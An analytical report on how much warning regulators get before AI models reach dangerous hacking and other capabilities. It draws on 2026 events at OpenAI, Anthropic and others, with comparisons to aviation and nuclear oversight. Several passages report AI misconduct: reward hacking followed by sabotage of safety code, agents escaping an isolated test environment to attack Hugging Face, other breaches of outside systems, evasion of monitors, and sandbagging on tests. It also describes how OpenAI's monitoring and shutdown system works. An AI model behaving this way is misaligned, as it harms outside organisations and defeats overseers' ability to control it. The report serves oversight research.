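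The most dramatic rise in scores has been on ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

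All three scores are for a standard set of supporting software, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. With a different set that included features OpenAI had designed, the same unchanged Astra model scored 99.9% on the same day. Comparing March's 0.5% with the 99.9% would therefore overstate how fast the models themselves had improved, but looking only at the standard score would underestimate what Astra could do with better tools.

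These results don't show that hacking or weapons skills will jump in the same way. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns new games, which is harmless in itself. Some of the progress may also have happened before scores began to rise, because a test on which every model scores near zero can't distinguish a model that is almost able to play from one that is far from it. But a developer that had set a danger threshold of 60% in March and tested only its major releases might have had just one intermediate score, in July, 41 days before Astra's.

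*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post analyzing Mythos Preview, examines whether the model was also a jump in general ability. It suggests that the model may belong to a new, larger tier of Anthropic models. Moving to a larger tier brings a one-off gain, after which progress could slow again. The post also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for the tests it uses internally, which would exaggerate the gain compared with Epoch AI's independent scores.

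A jump between two released models can also be a gradual rise that outsiders didn't see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. When the unreleased models are added to the graph, the pace appears to have risen. A regulator with access only to released models might therefore mistake a faster pace for a one-off step. This matters because a one-off step calls for care with the next new tier, while a faster pace shortens the notice for every later model.

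### Changes within a single training run

Some changes are abrupt, even for a developer who can examine every checkpoint. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines one of the best-understood cases, in which a model learns to recognize a repeated sequence of text and copy what came next the first time. It covers five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After training on about 1.07 billion tokens, or fragments of text, the models gained almost nothing from a repeated sequence. By the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they copied very well.

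Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so this change took less than half of 1% of the run. The same share of a 95-day run would be about eight hours. There is no good evidence that dangerous skills in large models appear that quickly, and a skill like hacking presumably depends on many smaller ones that a model learns at different times. But strict scoring doesn't explain every jump, because this one appeared on a continuous measure.

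The models also showed an early internal sign. Copying a repeated sequence depends on a simpler mechanism, in which part of the network keeps track of the preceding token. At 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could not yet copy, the researchers' measure of this mechanism had already reached about ten times its starting level. They compared this sign with an alarm based on the model's loss, using the best possible alarm setting chosen in hindsight. The internal sign came earlier than the alarm in four of the five sets and never came after the change.

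All five sets changed at the same point, probably because they shared the same training settings, so they are closer to one observation than to five independent ones. The researchers had also published a prediction beforehand, which was wrong about both the internal sign and the loss alarm. The internal sign came even earlier than they expected, and the loss alarm worked better.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a more general sign. Early in training, a model's internal representations collapse into fewer independent dimensions and later spread out again. Researchers trained models of six sizes and followed three hard tasks in each. In all 18 cases, the model learned the task only after the collapse had reached its lowest point. However, each run had only one collapse, so the 18 cases come from six collapses. Because the same collapse comes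 before every hard task, testers can't use it to predict which one the model will learn next, or when. The larger models learned the easy tasks during the collapse, which left no time for a warning.

The largest of those models had 151 million parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has about 2,700 times as many. But limited understanding may be a bigger obstacle than size. Researchers could find the early sign of copying because they already knew how the models do it. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model breaks into a computer network. The NRC accepts "leak before break" only for pipes that engineers believe they understand well enough to know how they fail, and few dangerous AI abilities would meet that standard.

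Post-training can also suddenly change how a model behaves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the checking software report success when the program didn't work. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew these tricks would earn a reward.

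The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its results worsened sharply on tests of other misconduct that it had not been trained to commit. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misconduct, even though the model still cheated. The researchers think the model had come to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that the instruction broke this link.

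The researchers had arranged the conditions to make cheating likely, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. The model became more willing to misuse the skills it had, not more skilled at anything dangerous, so a test of ability would not detect the change. The cheating gave no advance notice of the wider misconduct, because the two appeared together. But a developer can monitor for cheating continuously while the model trains, whereas broad tests of conduct take place at intervals. A stop triggered by the first clear cheating could therefore come before anyone used the changed model.

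### Whether the pace itself is rising

Past doubling times and points gained per year would overstate future warning time if AI models were speeding up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on computing, staff numbers and test results for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

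METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

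Anthropic had earlier been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its speed (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It was less confident in this judgement than before because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. The document published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

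These statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was asking how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI, while METR compared the present pace with the past one. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have been 1.2 times the old one:

speed-up from AI = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On these figures, METR could be right that progress had doubled, and Anthropic could also be right that AI had not doubled it. But METR also saw the private version of the August report and thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one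 of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's own estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the acceleration.

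Measures of how hard the company is working are even less reliable. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. If engineers contribute eight times as much code and models improve twice as fast, most of the extra code is evidently not making the models better, at least not yet.

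The remaining uncertainty is large enough that a halt could either succeed or come too late. In the earlier example, a test has a warning threshold of 60 and a danger threshold of 80, and scores rise by 2 points a week, so the warning comes 70 days before scores reach the danger threshold. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the warning comes 54 days before, and a 35-day response finishes with 19 days to spare. At twice the speed, the warning comes 35 days before, so the response finishes just as scores reach the danger threshold. At three times the speed, the warning comes 23 days before, and the halt is 12 days late.

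Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

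METR also considered whether the acceleration had already taken Anthropic past its early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the data throughout, but when the review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, the two organisations had still not settled whether the models had crossed it.

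## What tests and internal use reveal before release

Even if a dangerous skill grows steadily, testers get a warning only if they test the model while its ability is between the warning and danger thresholds. They can schedule tests the way aircraft engineers set inspection intervals.

### How much notice a warning threshold gives

Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months, and the developer sets the warning threshold at a quarter of the danger threshold. As with the 10-hour and 40-hour thresholds in the earlier example, that gives eight months of notice. If the developer tests every four months, two tests fall within that period, which matches the FAA's minimum of two chances to find a crack. The developer won't always get the full eight months, though. If the skill passes the warning threshold the day after a test, nobody finds out until the next one:

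shortest notice = 8 months − 4 months = 4 months, or about 122 days

That is still more than three times the 35-day response in the invented case at the start. The schedule fails if the skill doubles in less than about 79 days, because two doublings then take less than the 157 days needed for the gap between tests (122 days) and the response (35 days). METR's fastest estimate for AI models in general, a doubling every 89 days, is close to that limit.

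A sudden jump in capability can reduce warning time more than a fast trend does. If a new training method makes the next model four times as capable as the last, a model at the warning threshold is followed directly by one at the danger threshold, and all eight months of notice are lost. Testing checkpoints might restore that notice if the skill rose gradually during training, but testing released models more often would not, because there was no model in between to test.

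The developer could also set the warning threshold at a sixteenth of the danger threshold. That would give 16 months of notice, and eight would be left after a fourfold jump. But many harmless models would cross such a low threshold, and people might stop taking the warning seriously.

These calculations assume that the gap between an early skill and a dangerous one is large enough for testers to catch the early skill first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that nobody can currently justify this assumption. No method exists to predict the size of the gap, or whether there is one, and both skills might depend on the same underlying improvement and arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development if it is inadequate. A regulator could then act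 without the proof of danger that the NRC thought it needed to shut down Davis-Besse.

### When developers run their tests

Under their early safety frameworks, OpenAI tested each time "effective compute" doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If it grew tenfold a year, the three companies would have tested about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months. A company testing at the longest of these intervals could miss the whole eight months of notice in the example.

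The rule of testing at each doubling of compute is no longer in force. Post-training and better tools can make a model more capable with little change in its total compute, so a developer who waited for the next doubling could miss a large gain. OpenAI gave this kind of improvement as a reason for more frequent testing when it revised its framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

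OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safety reviews before research, internal use and release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a check during training too, saying that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It said OpenAI was still working towards a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that aviation and nuclear regulators expect.

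A review before each stage stops a developer from moving an unreviewed model forward, but it doesn't limit how much the model can gain within a stage. A rule that requires reviews at set intervals can limit that gain. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider updating its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if post-training changes what a model can do. A skill that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months, so most of a fourfold gap would close by the six-month deadline.

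Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff on a hypothetical US government AI project report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for halting.

Developers decide how long outside testers get. For the models with known dates, the compilation described earlier found that they had between three working days and four weeks. Developers may have cut their own testing too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for this work, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation speeds up existing tests, but it may help less when testers have to invent a new one.

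### How gaps in testing hide danger

Even a punctual test gives no warning about abilities it doesn't cover. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of how far this can leave testers behind. It works as follows:

1. All dangers lie on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. The AI's true level is hidden and rises over time.
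2. Each test looks for a particular level of danger. A test for a level that the AI hasn't reached always fails, so there are no false alarms.
3. Tests cover some levels better than others. The "sensitivity" at each level describes how well they cover it.
4. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. It is a lower bound, since the AI may be more dangerous than the tests show.

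To find the chance that testers have missed the crossing of a danger threshold, one adds up the sensitivity over all the levels between the threshold and the AI's true level:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−total sensitivity)

Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and the AI has reached level 10. Weak tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level have a total sensitivity of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 over the five levels above the threshold, and testers miss the crossing 8% of the time. If the testers have no money to test for severe dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the total falls to 0.5 + (4 × 0.1) = 0.9 and they miss the crossing 41% of the time.

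The table compares four of the cases. Good tests have a sensitivity of 2, a figure that reproduces the published results.

| Tests | Chance of still missing the crossing at level 10 | Average delay if testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Good at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Good up to level 6, then almost none | 9% | Just under 0.5 levels |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 41% | 1.27 levels |

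If danger rises by one level a month, a delay of 1.5 levels is about 46 days, longer than the lead time in the invented case. The delays in the last two rows look short only because they leave out cases in which testers never notice.

The position of the gap matters too. If good tests stop below the danger threshold, testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. If the gap is at the lower levels, with almost no tests until level 6 and good ones after it, testers usually don't notice the crossing at level 5 until the AI reaches the good tests. The formula's average estimate is only about 1 at the crossing, then rises sharply soon after level 6. To a regulator this would look like a jump in ability, although the danger had risen steadily.

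Building tests late has a similar effect. Testers have to do more work in less time and have fewer past results for judging how fast the danger is growing, so they are more likely to aim new tests at the wrong level. Bova and colleagues also simulate a company that funds tests generously at first, then cuts back under competition. Its estimates stay accurate while its models pass through the levels the early tests cover, then suddenly fall far behind. The researchers advise splitting a limited budget between tests just above the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

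None of these numbers comes from real AI systems. When Bova and colleagues tried to apply their method to published tests, they found it hard to infer how sensitive the tests were, and they accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their single scale can't describe an AI system that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology. Because their model has no false alarms, it can't be used to estimate how often a cautious regulator would halt a harmless system. The model is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for predicting how late a real warning would be.

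### Why weak elicitation understates ability

Testers can also choose the right task and still underestimate a model. If a model fails a hacking task, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong software or too little time. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A criminal who later finds a better method will get results that the testers didn't see.

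In the doubling example, if testers bring out only half of a model's ability, their results are one doubling behind and the warning comes four months late. If they bring out only a quarter, the warning comes on the day the model reaches the danger threshold. Weak elicitation can therefore remove all eight months of notice, just as a fourfold jump can. A developer who knew the size of the shortfall could lower the warning threshold to allow for it, but testers rarely know what they have failed to bring out.

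METR faced this problem when it tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Bova and colleagues note that METR expected the model's scores to be too low because it had limited computing time and little opportunity to improve the software through which the model worked. Better software can make a large difference, as it did to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

How hard testers need to try depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a developer can judge the risk from criminals by giving testers more help than any criminal would get, including a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If testers with those advantages fail, a customer who has only monitored access will probably fail too. This comparison doesn't work for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because testers would have to find the true limit of its ability. Models may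 also recognise that they are being tested and perform below their ability.

Safeguards can also distort test results. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Someone who tested only the public version might conclude that Astra was worse at hacking than Sol, when it was much better. The hacking results in OpenAI's September announcement came from a version with fewer restrictions.

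### OpenAI's hacking levels in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that models rated "High" have strong safeguards before release, and that models rated "Critical" also have them during development. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

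In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as having High hacking capability. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level. In early August, OpenAI tested Astra for several days and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

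If High is a warning threshold and Critical the danger threshold, the warning came about six months ahead, which is long compared with the doubling example. But the High rating covered everything from models that had just reached it to models about to reach Critical, so a regulator who followed only the ratings would have had no reason to expect a change in August.

A forecast could have filled the gap. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised to forecast risks in order to "develop lead times on safety and security measures". In June 2025 OpenAI did something similar for biology by describing its preparations as its models approached the High level. Its public notice about hacking came later in the process, when Astra might already have reached the danger threshold.

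OpenAI spent most of the 25 days from announcement to confirmation gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the test was too easy for the model, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in browser software made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on these flaws it found and used two previously unknown ones. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. A developer with a harder test ready could have settled the question sooner.

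The phrase "cannot rule out" let OpenAI act before it had proof. On 7 August, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In 1979, the NRC also acted without waiting for proof when it shut down five reactors after engineers had rechecked only part of the piping.

Even so, the halt came late for a rule meant to protect the development stage. The work OpenAI paused had been going ahead without the stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company began to require monitoring of all of Astra's tool use only after the 7 August finding. All these dates come from OpenAI, so an outsider could not tell whether a better test would have given the same result in July.

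### Sharing early findings

A regulator can't act on a warning that a company keeps to itself. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report even small steps towards a dangerous ability as soon as their tests reveal them. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The steps they want reported are precursors, the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires. A burglar, for example, must learn to handle tools before picking locks, and to pick locks before opening a vault.

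In Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills that lead to a dangerous capability in zones of increasing danger. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. An AI can't reason about undermining oversight until it can reason that other people are able to affect it. Under their proposal, developers would report each new skill to their government's AI safety institute, which would protect the information more strictly as models approached the final zone. Pistillo and Stix also say that institutes in different countries should alert each other.

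When they wrote, existing arrangements gave little notice. Companies generally published their findings on the day of release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, 86 days later. The EU's AI Act gave developers up to two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model had, or would have, high-impact capabilities. In the invented case, testers notice the danger on day 10. If the developer takes the full two weeks to report it, the regulator finds out on day 24 and takes 20 days to decide. The model is then shut down on day 49, nine days after the harm.

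A regulator that received reports of precursors would start work earlier. With Astra, a government could have tracked individual hacking skills during the months when the overall rating stayed at High. It might still have misjudged the date, as someone extending the trend in results on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack would have done.

The idea also depends on choosing the right precursors. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet show that a model must acquire one skill before another. If an AI developed the dangerous ability in a way no human had considered, testers could monitor every skill on their list and see no warning. The list would then have a similar flaw to the inspections of the MD-11's bearing, which were based on the assumption that a broken ring could not endanger the flight.

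### Harm during testing and internal use

A model can cause harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer's employees could also misuse a model that only they can access, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. In 2026, several companies' models did real damage, or nearly did, before release or during tests.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's agents had already entered a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

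Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three outside organisations during tests, starting in April. Google confirmed in September that its AI had been involved in a breach in May. According to a news report on US Representative Lieu's website, Meta disclosed around the beginning of August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because a testing company had set up the test wrongly.

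Times in the table run from the first day of each event. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible times. The last row describes a less serious incident in September, which OpenAI's new monitoring caught.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days |
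| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 days | 84 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 91–120 days | 91–120 days |
| Google breach | May | By September | September | At most 93–152 days | 93–152 days |
| Internet access during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 15 minutes | Up to 5 days |

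There may be many more such incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an accusation in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

The Hugging Face attack also shows that thorough testing can conflict with safe testing. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. But testers would have learned less about the danger with those safeguards on. A developer who wants to test a model's full abilities safely has to rely on isolating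 the test from the outside world, and in this case the isolation failed.

OpenAI could probably have found the tendency before the attack if it had thought to look, because one model showed it often in later tests. For those tests, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and set up decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used for customers, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

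There was also time to stop the attack after it had begun. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In July, however, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

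OpenAI has since tried to reduce its response time to about an hour. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. A control system can stop the model within 35 seconds of the decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the control system fails, it blocks requests to the most advanced research models, much as a reactor's control rods fall when the current stops. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors.

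The monitoring had its first real trial in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. This incident is better evidence than the replay of the Hugging Face attack, because the designers of the new system already knew what that attack looked like. But OpenAI reported at Astra's release that the model could sometimes evade monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

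A developer that can stop its own model in an hour can act on 30 hours' warning. A regulator would need the developer to pass the warning on at once, and none of these companies is known to have done so before July. If they had discovered and reported each incident as it happened, a regulator would have known about Anthropic's first breach in April, Google's in May and the Medicare access on 18 June. The Medicare report alone would have come 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. That would have been too little time for the hypothetical 35-day response, but enough for the regulator to order developers to isolate hacking tests or monitor every run. A regulator who relied on public disclosures would have heard of the attack from Hugging Face on 16 July, and could not have known before 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

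## How fast a released model spreads and whether it can be withdrawn

After a model's general release, a halt can prevent most of the harm only if few people have already used it dangerously and the developer can withdraw it from everyone. A new model reaches people much faster than a new aircraft does. Withdrawing it can also be faster, unless it is open-weight.

### How fast exposure grows

Boeing delivered the first 737 MAX in May 2017. When authorities grounded the plane in March 2019, after its second fatal crash, airlines had about 387 of them, so the fleet had grown by an average of 17 or 18 aircraft a month. If each made four flights a day with 150 passengers, the fleet was carrying about 1.6 million passengers a week.

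OpenAI can give ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users a new model by changing which model answers them, without having to deliver anything. If a tenth of them used the new model in its first week, it would reach 120 million people, more than 70 times as many as the Boeing 737 MAX carried in a week after 22 months of deliveries.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread at a similar speed. On its release day, 9 June 2026, customers could reach it through Anthropic and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone with access, and far fewer people may have tried it.

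Fast growth helps developers find minor faults. Suppose a fault does harm in one conversation in a million. If each of the 120 million people has one conversation in the first week, the fault does harm about 120 times, and the developer will probably hear about it within days. The once-in-a-million-flights fault described earlier would take about 21 months on average to appear in the MAX fleet at its March 2019 size. But hearing about a fault quickly is little use if the first harmful conversation leads to a catastrophe.

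Having more users also means having more people who might deliberately misuse the model. Suppose one person in ten million is willing and able to attack a hospital's network with it. There would be about 12 such people among 120 million users, and probably none among the staff of a few dozen carefully chosen companies.

### Switching off a hosted model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, some of its testers had thought before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because its formal tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. The update had reached users by 25 April. OpenAI acted only after users complained. It began restoring the previous version on 28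 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version to restore, as airlines did when the A320's software proved faulty. Airlines couldn't convert a 737 MAX into an older aircraft, and the FAA kept the type grounded for 20 months.

A developer can also switch off a hosted model in every country at once. Anthropic cut off customers' access to Fable 5 worldwide within about five hours of receiving a written order from the US government. Aviation authorities each decide for their own country, and China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

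Switching off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Someone who used Fable 5 in its first three days to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw after the model was switched off. The developer may also need help from the cloud companies that offer the model to switch it off, and can't switch off a stolen copy.

### What a halt achieves when others can supply the same ability

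Much of the protection on a hosted model comes from classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and block suspicious ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Training the model itself to refuse doesn't solve the problem. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that researchers have shown that someone with access to a model's parameters can always find a way round its refusals.

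Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. This limits what a halt at one company can achieve, because other people keep working:

delay to the ability = the length of the halt, or the time until someone else supplies the ability, whichever is shorter

An 18-day halt therefore delays an ability by 18 days at most. A one-year halt at one company delays it by about four months if open models follow with their average lag, and by less if a rival releases something similar sooner. Amodei has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival may well release it before an open model does.

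A halt achieves less the later it comes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by four months, a comparable one would be available to download around 7 August. The government ordered the halt on Mythos Preview's successors on 12 June, so even a permanent halt would have gained only about eight weeks before that.

The four-month lag is an average based on broad measures of ability, and the lag for a particular danger may be very different. Around the end of June, The Wall Street Journal reported a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had equalled Mythos. Kahn doubted this. GLM-5.2 could find many of the same software flaws, but so could several other public models, and there was no sign that GLM-5.2 could combine flaws into a working attack by itself, as Mythos could. Open models had roughly caught up at finding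 flaws, and Kahn thought they were probably only months away from combining them into attacks by themselves.

A halt may also lengthen the lag. If open developers train partly on answers from the leading hosted models, switching off one of those models will slow these developers down, and the halt will achieve more than the formula implies.

A few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each week, they will have fixed about 24% of them after 18 days and about 83% after 17 weeks. They will fix fewer if the halt takes away the model they are using to find the flaws, as the June order did for the companies using Mythos 5.

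### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their models for government review before release. Participation was voluntary, and the government had no formal power to approve them.

The US government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The Commerce Department found no significant problem in its tests, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

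Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. At their suggestion he phoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

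Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). People briefed on the discussions gave The New York Times much the same account, but put the call at 1:15 p.m.

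The written order, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign citizen in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

The 90-minute deadline came in the telephone call about four hours before the order, which took effect immediately. Some secondary reports wrongly describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The sources for the deadline are unnamed, and Anthropic's statement that evening didn't mention it.

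About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the end of public access. A government can decide and act far faster than in the invented case at the start, where deciding took 20 days and stopping took 5. But this left the government little time to examine the evidence. Some officials had also wanted controls before they heard from Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, was pressing for controls before Fable 5 came out. But people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that NSA officials had no part in the decision on 12 June.

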